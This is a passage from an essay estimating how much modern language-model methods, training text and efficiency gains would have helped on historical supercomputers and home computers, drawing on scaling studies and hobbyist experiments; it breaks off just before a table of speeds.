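*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides methods into two groups. Compute-independent methods help about equally at small and large scales, while compute-dependent methods help little or even do harm at small scales but give large benefits at bigger ones. The paper puts the Transformer in the compute-dependent group and estimates its efficiency gain at 20 to 50 times, based on published machine translation results. In translating English to German, the smaller version of the first Transformer beat the best earlier system with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of about 23 times.

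Their own experiments used nanoGPT, an earlier program by Karpathy for training models like GPT-2. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. These sizes are close to the 69 million parameters that would have suited a year of training on the CM-5. The gain is the number of steps the basic version took to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified version took.

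| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues class the first three methods as compute-independent. The combined gain of about 3.5 at the smaller size is good evidence that some modern methods would have helped on a machine like the CM-5. However, the gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it was not really independent of scale. If that trend is real, these methods help small computers more than large ones. FlashAttention barely changes the amount of arithmetic. It saves time by using a GPU's fast memory more efficiently, so it could not have done the same for a Cray-1.

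Multi-query and sparse attention reduce the memory or work needed to compare tokens. Both lowered efficiency at the smaller model size and barely changed it at the larger one, which fits the idea that gains depend on compute. But neither method produced a large gain at any scale tested. The table is also inconsistent with the losses in the same paper. At 110 million parameters, the basic version had a loss of 3.542, while sparse attention reached 3.42 and multi-query attention 3.54. Because both losses are lower, the gains should be at least 1 by the paper's definition.

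The experiments did not compare a Transformer with an LSTM or include mixture-of-experts models, and these are the most important cases. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) suggests that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, but acknowledges that the classification relies heavily on earlier publications instead of tests at many scales.

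### How reliable is the LSTM comparison?

The case for a steeper Transformer curve therefore depends mainly on the LSTM experiments, which were small. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Extending the fitted curve from there to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP covers five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation Epoch AI calls heroic. Even the 29-fold gain probably involves some extrapolation, because the curve implies an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4.

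Small errors in the slope greatly change the estimated gain over such a wide range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer's exponent agrees with one from an independent study, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how LSTMs scale. They acknowledge that more careful tuning might improve the LSTM's slope.

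The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. All the models used GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The largest LSTM was 384 numbers wide, so its token table took up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters. That left about 1.2 million for the recurrent network, compared with about 16 million for the layers of the largest Transformer. Most of the LSTM's arithmetic therefore went into scoring the vocabulary. Its training corrections also reached back only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could use 128. The researchers tried a two-layer LSTM, but it was worse at every scale and had a shallower slope. They did not try a small vocabulary, which a Cray-1 programmer would have wanted.

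Experiments with newer recurrent networks have produced different results. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM, in 672 training runs of between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. This range includes the yearly compute budgets of ASCI Red, the Earth Simulator, BlueGene/L and Roadrunner. Throughout the range, xLSTM had the lower loss for the same compute. At 22 tokens per parameter, the exponent relating loss to compute was 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer. These two exponents are close, but they are not comparable with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who subtracted the loss floor first.

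The team that ran the comparison also developed xLSTM, so it had a reason to tune xLSTM well. Most of the runs also used texts of 8,192 tokens, and comparing every token with the earlier ones takes a Transformer a lot of computation at that length. An old computer would have used much shorter texts, and xLSTM's advantage shrinks as texts get shorter, although it still did better than the Transformer at 2,048 tokens.

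*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple, 2025) stayed closer to the original LSTM. It simplified the LSTM's memory so that each number in it updates separately, then used this simplified LSTM in place of attention in a modern Transformer. It also added a few parts from Mamba, a recent recurrent design. At about 400 million parameters, the resulting model was worse than an ordinary Transformer. Its perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, was 18.4, compared with 17.0 for the Transformer. At about 7 billion parameters it was better, at 9.16 compared with 9.55. In these runs, the LSTM-based model gained more from scale than the Transformer did, which is the opposite of what the small experiments suggest.

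However, nobody had the newer networks in 1997, and their designers took many of the parts around the memory from Transformers. The results therefore do not show that a plain LSTM would have kept up. They suggest that a good slope does not require comparing each token directly with the others, and that the layers around the memory, or better tuning, may explain part of the gap. A 1990s laboratory could have benefited from instructions for either the newer networks or Transformers.

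Counting arithmetic operations also leaves out how well each model runs in parallel. An ordinary LSTM has to process the tokens of a text one after another, while a Transformer can process them all at once during training and so make better use of a GPU's thousands of small processors. Danieli and colleagues developed a new way to solve the LSTM's equations in parallel, which was up to 665 times as fast as the simple sequential method. On a Cray-1, with its single processor, the Transformer would have had much less of a speed advantage.

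### What the old computers would have gained

The table below uses the fitted curves to estimate how much compute an LSTM would need to match a modern Transformer trained for a year on each old supercomputer. It also shows how long a later machine would take to supply that compute, again at 30% utilisation.

| Machine | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Time on a later machine |
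|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 (1976) | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | A week on the CM-5 (1993) |
| CM-5 (1993) | 5.7 × 10¹⁷ | 70 | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | Six weeks on the Earth Simulator (2002) |
| ASCI Red (1997) | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 220 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | Ten months on BlueGene/L (2005) |
| Earth Simulator (2002) | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 870 | 3.0 × 10²³ | 21 months on Titan (2012) |

The Cray-1's row is the most reliable because its budget is close to the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9. The other rows depend increasingly on the LSTM's slope, which is uncertain. If those rows are roughly right, knowing about the Transformer in 1997 would have helped as much as about eight years of progress in supercomputers.

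Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the methods of 2023 give a total efficiency gain of only about 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOP, somewhat more than a PC from 2001 could do in a year. They note that Moore's law would improve hardware by more than that in a decade, about 32 times. Their estimate includes an assumed factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which may be too high at this scale. Forethought cites later studies that put the gain from these models at 7 times with 10²² FLOP and 20 times with 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. Mixture-of-experts models also have to store many more parameters than they use for each token, which would have been awkward on a Cray-1 with eight megabytes of memory.

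However, the figure of 20 leaves out gains from better text and better tokenisers. Using estimates from other studies, Gundlach and colleagues suggest factors of about 3 and 1.6 for these, which would raise the total to nearly 100 if the gains multiplied. Their own ablations suggest that such gains often don't multiply. Filtering out poor text may be an exception to the pattern of smaller gains on small computers, since Forethought also cites a study in which it helped small training runs but eventually harmed large ones.

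The figure also leaves out anything introduced after mid-2023. Gundlach estimated that efficiency in the NanoGPT speedrun grew by a factor of 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026, which suggests that newer optimisers and other changes have added a good deal for models small enough to train on the CM-5. A total gain of 20 times is therefore a cautious estimate for a small machine with the methods of 2026. A few hundred times is possible, but many thousands is not plausible at that scale.

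None of this reduces the model sizes worked out earlier for each supercomputer, because those came directly from experiments with Transformers.

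## Whether the training text would have been available

A model sized for a year of training on the Cray-1 would have needed 71 million tokens of text, and one sized for Titan would have needed 750 billion. Libraries held plenty of text in 1976, but a computer can train only on text that someone has typed, scanned or collected in digital form.

The best-known digital text collection of the 1970s was the Brown Corpus, which contains 1,014,312 words in samples of about 2,000 words from each of 500 documents printed in 1961. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) used the corpus to test a model that predicted each word from the two before it. To train the model, the IBM researchers gathered 583 million words from 18 sources. The news agency UPI supplied 204 million. Another 93 million came from depositions in a court case involving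 IBM, and about 80 million from office correspondence at IBM and the oil company Amoco. Much of this text would have been unavailable to a laboratory without IBM's contacts.

IBM got another part of the collection largely by luck. In the mid-1980s, a magnetic tape arrived at its research centre with fourteen years of Hansard, the record of Canadian parliamentary debates. According to The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, the IBM researcher John Cocke had learned of the tape from a stranger on a plane, and nobody knows who sent it. Brown, Lai and Mercer (1991), in *Aligning Sentences in Parallel Corpora*, counted 85 million words of English and 98 million of French. Matching the sentences in the two languages took an IBM mainframe ten days. IBM used sentence pairs like these to build its translation system, described in *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues,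 1994).

In the 1990s, the Linguistic Data Consortium began distributing large text collections to researchers. The test collection in *TIPSTER Complete* filled three CD-ROMs with newspaper articles, trade magazines and government notices. *North American News Text Corpus* (Graff, 1995) contained 173 million words from the New York Times and 52 million from the news service of the Los Angeles Times and Washington Post, as well as text from other sources. The consortium's *English Gigaword* (2003) had about 1.8 billion words of news. The 2005 edition had 2.3 billion, and the consortium puts the fifth edition, which covers 1994 to 2010, at over four billion.

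The web was much larger. In August 2006, Franz and Brants announced in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* that Google had processed 1,024,908,267,229 words from public web pages. They wrote that similar language models had usually learned from a few billion words at most. Google had the running text needed for a proper language model, but it shared only counts of words and of sequences of up to five words, on six DVDs, and left out sequences that appeared fewer than 40 times. A Transformer trained by researchers who bought the DVDs could never have learned from these counts to use more than the previous four words.

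### When text was the tighter limit

A modern tokeniser produces roughly four tokens for every three English words. The table below uses this ratio to compare the amount of training text each supercomputer would have needed with a large text collection from about the same time. The last column shows how many times a training run would have had to go through that collection.

| Machine | Tokens needed | Collection | Size in tokens | Passes |
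|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 (1976) | 71 million | Brown Corpus | 1.4 million | 50 |
| CM-5 (1993) | 1.4 billion | IBM's 18 sources | 780 million | 1.8 |
| ASCI Red (1997) | 5.8 billion | IBM's 18 sources | 780 million | 7 |
| Earth Simulator (2002) | 34 billion | English Gigaword, first edition | 2.4 billion | 14 |
| BlueGene/L (2005) | 95 billion | English Gigaword, second edition | 3.1 billion | 31 |
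| Roadrunner (2008) | 180 billion | Google's web text of 2006 | 1.4 trillion | 0.13 |
| Titan (2012) | 750 billion | Google's web text of 2006 | 1.4 trillion | 0.55 |

A team that relied on these published or privately gathered collections would have been limited more by text than by arithmetic from 1976 until at least 2005. By 2006, arithmetic was the tighter limit for a team with Google's web pages, even on Titan.

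A team that could copy the web might have had enough text in the late 1990s. Hawking, Thistlewaite and Harman wrote in *Scaling Up the TREC Collection* (1999) that many searches already ran over collections of tens or hundreds of gigabytes. English text takes about four bytes per token, so 100 gigabytes would hold around 12 billion tokens even if half of it were formatting code. That is twice what a training run on ASCI Red would have needed, though duplicate pages would have reduced the amount of usable text.

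Home computers were so slow that they would rarely have run out of training text. A PC from 2001 could have used about 150 million tokens in a year of training, fewer than the New York Times articles in Graff's collection contain. The Brown Corpus alone would have been enough for an IBM PC of the early 1980s.

Storage was not a serious obstacle either. At four bytes per token, the Cray-1's 71 million tokens would take up 284 megabytes, which fits on one of NCAR's sixteen disk drives. Each drive cost at most about 550,000 dollars, the price of the whole system divided by sixteen, and probably far less. ASCI Red's text would have fitted on about 36 CD-ROMs and the Earth Simulator's on about 30 DVDs. Google's trillion words would take up five or six terabytes, which was a lot for a university in 2006 but not for a search company.

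### Using the same text more than once

A team with too little text could have trained on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to test how well this works. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

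Further passes help less and less. If U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, their formula for the equivalent amount of new text is:

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

The Earth Simulator would have gone through the first edition of English Gigaword about 14 times, processing 34 billion tokens in total. By this formula, those tokens would have been worth about 23 billion new ones. The result can never exceed 16U, however many passes a run makes. For the Brown Corpus, that limit is about 22 million tokens, less than a third of what the Cray-1 needed.

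The formula overestimates the benefit of heavy repetition because it assumes that more passes never do harm, but a model eventually starts memorising its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated runs with single passes over the same text, and about a quarter of the repeated runs had a higher loss than the single pass. It also found that a second pass was worth nearly as much as new text. With up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after four or five passes.

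For a billion different tokens, only slightly more than IBM had gathered by 1992, their formula predicts the lowest loss from a model with 297 million parameters trained on 5.6 passes through the text. Training it takes 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is what ASCI Red could do in a year. The model is about as large as the one that unlimited text would have allowed. The formula also predicts that using repeated text instead of new text would have raised the loss by about 0.03 bits per byte. For comparison, nanochat's total loss is about 0.72 bits per byte, although on different text.

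A shortage of text would have limited the faster machines more. Chai and Xiong's fit predicts that beyond a certain point, extra computation raises the loss, however a team divides it between a larger model and more passes over the same text. If their trend continues to the 2.4 billion tokens of English Gigaword, that point comes at roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a fifth of the Earth Simulator's yearly computing budget.

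More careful training can use some of the remaining computation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. They found that large models needed up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorising. They also trained several models separately and combined their predictions (ensembling). Together, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would have with 3.75 times as much text.

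If each of the five models was trained for 16 passes through the text, training them all took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would have taken the Earth Simulator about five months. Training them the same way on all of English Gigaword would have taken twelve times as long, so a team in 2002 could have used only a smaller version of the method.

Adding computer code can also help when prose is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python programs could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on ordinary language. A computing laboratory in the 1990s would have had some code of its own, though perhaps not billions of tokens.

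### Typing and scanning printed books

In 1976 a team could have hired typists to enter the training text. Training on the Cray-1 would have required about 53 million words. At 50 words a minute, typing them takes around 18,000 hours, or a year's work for nine people. This would have cost little compared with the computer. Typing enough text for the CM-5 would have taken 175 people a year, and for the Earth Simulator more than 4,000.

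Scanning is much faster, but it requires optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of letters into text. MIT FutureTech points out that OCR is an AI technology that improves when more computing power is used to train it. A shortage of computing power would therefore have limited the supply of text as well.

Some recent models have been trained only on text scanned from old print. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens. The 260 billion tokens would be enough for any of the supercomputers except Titan, and a trillion would be enough for Titan too.

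Other languages have less text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports collecting 6.7 billion tokens of Polish from before 1918, which would have been enough for a training run on ASCI Red but too little for one on the Earth Simulator. In the paper's experiments, moving up to the next model size reduced the loss about twice as much as a second pass over the text.

Scanning errors make this text much less useful. In tests by Levine and colleagues, models trained on the output of ordinary OCR software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies that people had typed. Simple rules for removing obvious errors raised this to about 70%. People could have written such rules in any decade, but OCR software in the 1990s probably made more mistakes.

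*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model that is useful to compare with GPT-2. The model was trained for about 2.6 passes over 54 billion tokens of text printed between 1700 and 1913, almost all from books in Harvard's libraries. Training took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly two to thirty times as much as for GPT-2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of science questions and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation for a passage.

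| Model | Training text | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 1700 to 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2, largest version | Web pages | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |

Despite the extra computation, the 1913 model did worse than GPT-2 on two of the tests and about equally well on the third. talkie did better than GPT-2, but took at least eight times as much computation to train. The tests put models trained on old books at some disadvantage, because they use modern language and include questions about later discoveries. Levine and colleagues also trained an identical model on modern web pages. That model did better than talkie on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. On basic language understanding and arithmetic, the two models were similar.

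A team in 2002 could also have scanned books and magazines published after 1930, including recent ones, if their publishers agreed.

### How much better text is worth

In September 2026, two researchers reported an experiment that separates the benefit of better text from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in network design, optimiser and training schedule. The collections run from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, for which a trained program selected useful pages from a much larger crawl.

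They trained combinations of these with five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each. All the models used the same tokeniser and read up to 2,048 tokens at a time. Because losses on different texts are not comparable, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests with mostly multiple-choice questions.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and the newer recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These are efficiency gains of 1.51 and 1.24 times a year. Changing both together reduced the compute by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 times a year, rather than the factor of 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

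The compute budgets include those of the CM-5 and ASCI Red, so this is unusually direct evidence about machines of that size. It suggests that a team with an early Transformer would have gained more from better text than from six years of improvements to the model. Byrnes's rough breakdown of the savings in nanochat also attributes more of them to better text than to better learning methods.

But the ratio could be quite different for large models. The researchers think small models benefit more from carefully selected text because they have little capacity to spare for useless material. Many changes to model design help mainly with long texts or with keeping very large training runs stable, and neither matters much at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers tuned only the learning rate thoroughly, and did not test improved tokenisers or training on text written by other models.

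The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a collection from 2020 that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. OLMES consists largely of questions in ordinary English, so much of the Pile's specialised material may not have helped. A programming test would probably have ranked the collections differently. The figures for the Pile also rely on extrapolation, and each combination in the full grid of recipes and collections was trained only once.

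The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a broader version of the argument, which Epoch AI considers the best case for data as the main source of progress. Millidge compares Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, from 2025. Their designs and training methods are nearly the same, but Qwen3 does far better on tests, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to the training text. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to text that closely matches the skills they want, much of it written by other models or by paid experts. Surge AI, which supplies such material, reportedly had yearly revenue of over a billion dollars in 2025.

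Millidge bases this judgement on experience and gives no detailed measurements. Epoch AI isn't sure that better data explains all of the progress, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic text still find very fast progress.

### Making better text without a later model

If most of the efficiency gain comes from better text, written instructions alone would have given an earlier decade less of that gain. The twelvefold gain in the 2026 experiment relied on text that people wrote on the web in the 2010s. It also required far more text than the model needed, because selecting the best pages meant discarding most of them. If a team with only 780 million tokens for ASCI Red had discarded 90% of them, it would have had to repeat the rest dozens of times.

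A team with a web crawl could have filtered it in 2005 without a later model. People could have rated a sample of pages, as a large language model did for FineWeb-Edu. Rating 100,000 pages at one minute each would take about 1,700 hours, less than a year's work for one person. Running a ten-million-parameter classifier trained on those ratings over all of Google's 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1% of the computation BlueGene/L could do in a year. Human ratings might have been less consistent, though, and nobody in 2005 knew which pages made the best training text.

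Distillation would have been harder to use on earlier computers because its savings depend on having a larger "teacher" model that has already been trained. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. That 3% does not include training BERT. A team in 2002 would have had to train both models, so distillation would have given it a smaller model that took less compute to run, but would not have reduced the total training compute.

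A model can learn from a teacher no stronger than itself. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model was better than its teacher, and matched their estimate of what a single model of unlimited size could learn from the original text. They also distilled eight combined models into one and kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. Both methods would have worked on an older machine with enough spare computing time.

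It is unclear how many times a team could have repeated this. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that combining several self-distilled models gives no better final result than combining ordinary ones, so self-distillation and ensembling seem to provide much the same benefit. Rephrasing documents with a model did add to the benefit of ensembling, but the model must be able to rewrite a passage without losing its meaning.

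Some work on old print shows how a team could have made its own training material for an assistant. Luo and colleagues took answers from historical documents and trained their 1913 model to write suitable questions for them. They started with 1,000 examples and ended with 287,860 question-answer pairs. Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions, though people could have done so, and another language model discarded poor results. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and the model's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They hope to use later versions of their own model as the judge, which would better test what an isolated project could do.

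Writing good training text from scratch, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did for TinyStories, would have been the hardest step. A BlueGene/L model could probably have sorted pages and drafted simple questions, but its stories and explanations would have contained many mistakes, which the next model would have learned. Titan's model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, would have been the first with a reasonable chance of writing useful lessons for a smaller model, but it would not have been ready until 2013.

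## Experiments that put modern methods on old machines and old tasks

Most of the evidence about what old computers could have done comes from formulas and from models trained on modern chips. A few people, mostly hobbyists, have run more direct tests. Some trained or ran small models on old machines. Others applied modern methods to an old task or slowed a modern program down to the speed of an old computer.

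### Training a Transformer on a PDP-11

*ATTN/11* (2026), by the developer dbrll, describes training a Transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer with 32 kilobytes of memory. Because the machine did the training itself, the experiment is evidence about whether computers of that era could have trained such a model, not just run one.

The model has a single layer and 1,216 parameters. It learns from examples to reverse a sequence of eight digits. The first version, written in Fortran IV, needed 1,500 training steps at about 15 seconds each, which dbrll estimated would take 6.5 hours.

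The first improvement was to tune the learning rates by hand. The rate had been 0.01 for every parameter, and dbrll raised it to 0.08 for the attention parameters, which learn where each digit should go, and lowered it to 0.0025 for the output layer. This cut training to 600 steps and an estimated 2.5 hours. Adam would have adjusted the rates automatically, but its extra storage would have increased the memory the program needed from 32 kilobytes to 64. It would also have added a square root and a division to every parameter update.

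Next, dbrll rewrote the program in the processor's own instructions, using fixed-point arithmetic, which represents each fraction as a whole number of small units. When the model makes predictions, the unit is 1/256, so the program stores 1.5 as 384. When it calculates corrections, which are often tiny, the unit is 1/32,768, so the program stores 0.25 as 8,192. To multiply 1.5 by 0.25, the processor works out 384 × 8,192 = 3,145,728 and divides by 256, which only requires shifting the binary digits eight places. The result is 12,288 units of 1/32,768, or 0.375. The program also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each parameter, so that small corrections add up instead of being rounded away.

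The model also needs exponentials to turn its scores into probabilities. Calculating them is slow on a PDP-11, so the program looks them up in a precomputed table of 256 values. It subtracts each score from the highest one and uses the difference to choose an entry. For a score that is 1 below the highest, it reads entry 32, which holds e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

The final version learned the task in 350 steps, which took 5.5 minutes, and reversed all ten test sequences. That is about 70 times faster than the first estimate. Each step was about 16 times faster, at just under a second, and training needed about a quarter as many steps.

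Another hobbyist project shows how much the software matters. In *MacMind*, SeanFDZ describes training a model of the same size on a Macintosh SE/30, a newer computer than the PDP-11. The code is in HyperTalk, a scripting language that the computer interprets as the program runs. Each step took several seconds, and the model needed a whole night to learn a different fixed reordering of eight digits.

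Reversing digits is a good test of whether a training program works, but it provides little evidence about language. The first digit of the answer is always the last digit of the input, so the model only has to learn which position to copy from, whereas the words that matter in a sentence depend on the other words. The task is so simple that dbrll could leave out the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters in a typical Transformer. It also has an exact answer, so the loss can fall almost to zero, and a program can generate as many examples as training needs.

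We can use the PDP-11's speed to estimate how it would handle a task closer to language. If each training step used one sequence of eight digits, the machine did about 60,000 operations per second. At that rate, the 180 million operations needed to train Karpathy's name generator would take about 50 minutes. But dbrll's program uses about eight bytes per parameter, so the generator's 4,192 parameters would need slightly more than the machine's 32 kilobytes of memory. A machine with 64 kilobytes could probably have trained it, although training might have taken more steps without Adam.

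### Retraining a digit reader from 1989

In 2022 Karpathy tested how far modern methods could improve a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits in postcodes. It may have been the first practical system trained entirely by backpropagation. Karpathy kept its size of 9,760 parameters and its 7,291 training images of 16 by 16 pixels, but changed the training methods and small parts of the design. This experiment is also about what training could have achieved in 1989, although he ran it on a modern laptop.

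The original training run took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 102 of its test images. Karpathy's laptop repeated the run in about 90 seconds, and his copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 images. The results differ partly because the original images are lost, so he used shrunken images from a later collection. He then added modern methods one after another:

| Version | Passes through the training images | Mistakes on the test images |
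|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 system | 23 | 82 |
| With a modern loss | 23 | 87 |
| With the AdamW optimiser as well | 23 | 72 |
| With shifted images as well | 60 | 43 |
| With dropout and a simpler activation function as well | 80 | 32 |

With the modern loss, which is the one language models use, the network made no mistakes on the training images but slightly more than before on the test images, which means it had memorised its examples. The later changes mostly reduced this problem. Shifting images by up to one pixel gave the network more varied examples. Dropout switches off a random quarter of the numbers entering one layer at each step, so the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

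Most of the improvement required more computation. With the original 23 passes, the best version made 72 mistakes, only ten fewer than the copy. The final version needed about 3.5 times as many passes, and Karpathy estimates that the Sun workstation would have taken almost 12 days to train it. But extra passes barely helped the original system, so the new methods made the additional computation useful.

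More data also helped. With 50,000 images instead of 7,291, the original methods made 54 mistakes, and the modern ones made 24. In 1989, someone would have had to pay people to label the additional images.

Karpathy also tried a tiny Transformer for images, with about as many parameters and as much arithmetic as the original network, but it did worse. This fits the evidence from language models that a Transformer's advantage shrinks on small computers. He noted that many other recent methods matter only for much larger networks, and concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have run out of improvements without a bigger computer.

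People still disagree about how much a lack of computing power held back neural networks at the time. On Hacker News, the user rahen argued that researchers mainly lacked the right ideas and enough data, since a workstation in the early 1990s could train LeNet-5, a later network for reading digits with about 65,000 parameters. Another user replied by quoting a paper's estimate that such a network would have taken several weeks to train in 1989 and needed more data than was available.

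### Modern chess programs at old speeds

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the blogger hippke used chess to study how well modern software would run on old hardware. The experiment limited how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of its type, could examine. The program then played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs. Only its speed was held at the old level, and it had a modern amount of memory. To work out which processors could examine the same number of positions, hippke used published benchmarks rather than running the program on old computers.

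The modern chess program Stockfish 8 played as well as Garry Kasparov at about 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994 could do 70 MIPS, whereas IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997 when he was world champion, was a supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips. Stockfish's advantage over older programs was equivalent to at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation. The advantage was smaller on the slower 386 computers of the 1980s, which hippke thinks could not have done much with any program.

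In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke revised an earlier estimate using speeds that people had measured by running Stockfish on real PCs. The new estimate was that Stockfish 8 could have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC, whereas the PC programs available at the time reached that level only in about 2006.

The date may be even earlier, judging by the underlying figures. Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on the Elo scale of playing strength by examining about 83,000 positions per move. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could examine about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds allowed for each move in the tests. But hippke warns that the speeds matched to each year could be off by a factor of a few, which is enough to explain the difference.

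The same tests show how quickly Stockfish gets worse on very slow machines. Halving its computation from 17.5 million positions per move lowered its rating by only 14 Elo points, but halving it from 8,500 lowered it by 335.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke ran the reverse test, giving older programs modern hardware. Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games to a current version of Stockfish, so hippke could not measure how far behind it was. The 2013 version of Stockfish, however, could match the 2021 version with about 32 times as much computation, while affordable processors had become only about eight times as fast. The software's efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, although hippke tested only fast games.

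These results partly support McCarthy's belief that better programs could play chess at a human level with much less calculation. However, chess suits old computers better than language does. Stockfish 8 searches through moves and judges positions with compact rules, while a language model has to store words and facts in its parameters. Chess programs based on neural networks have a similar disadvantage. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a slow processor, and hippke notes that larger networks might not run on old machines at all.

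Stockfish also depends on modern computers for its development, which these tests do not measure. Its developers run thousands of fast games to check whether a change helps. A 1997 PC could have run the finished program, but developing it on that PC would have taken much longer.

### Language models on home computers

Several hobbyists have run language models on home computers from the 1980s and 1990s, but the models were trained on modern computers, often on text generated by other models.

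Soul Player C64 is a Transformer with about 25,000 parameters that runs on an unmodified Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. It takes about a minute to generate each token, adunk reports in *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*. Its tokens cover only lowercase letters, spaces and basic punctuation. The developer warns that it "will produce broken sentences", in notes quoted in a discussion of *Soul Player C64* (2026), which adunk posted.

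According to AIToolly's *Soul Player C64* (2026), the program's whole-number calculations originally made the attention scores so small that they were indistinguishable, so the model could not give more weight to the earlier tokens that mattered. Dividing the scores by a number one-eighth as large fixed the problem.

Another project, Llama2.c64, runs a larger model with 260,000 parameters, but Hackaday (2025) reports that it needs two megabytes of extra memory. A standard Commodore 64 has 64 kilobytes.

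A program fits on such a small machine more easily if it doesn't have to write sentences. HarryR's *Z80-μLM* describes a 40-kilobyte chatbot for the Z80, a processor from 1976. Each of its parameters has only four possible values, so the program can replace multiplication with addition and subtraction. It replies in one or two words, such as "MAYBE". It largely ignores word order, so it can barely distinguish "open the door and turn on the lights" from "turn on the door and open the lights".

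PCs from the 1990s can run models that write simple stories. Karpathy trained a family of these on the TinyStories collection, with between 260,000 and 110 million parameters, and wrote a short program to run them. Yeo (2025) adapted the program for DOS, the operating system on most early PCs. The company EXO Labs adapted it for a Pentium II with Windows 98, using a compiler that was 26 years old, and describes the results in *Running Llama on Windows 98*. The table gives the speeds they measured, in tokens per second:

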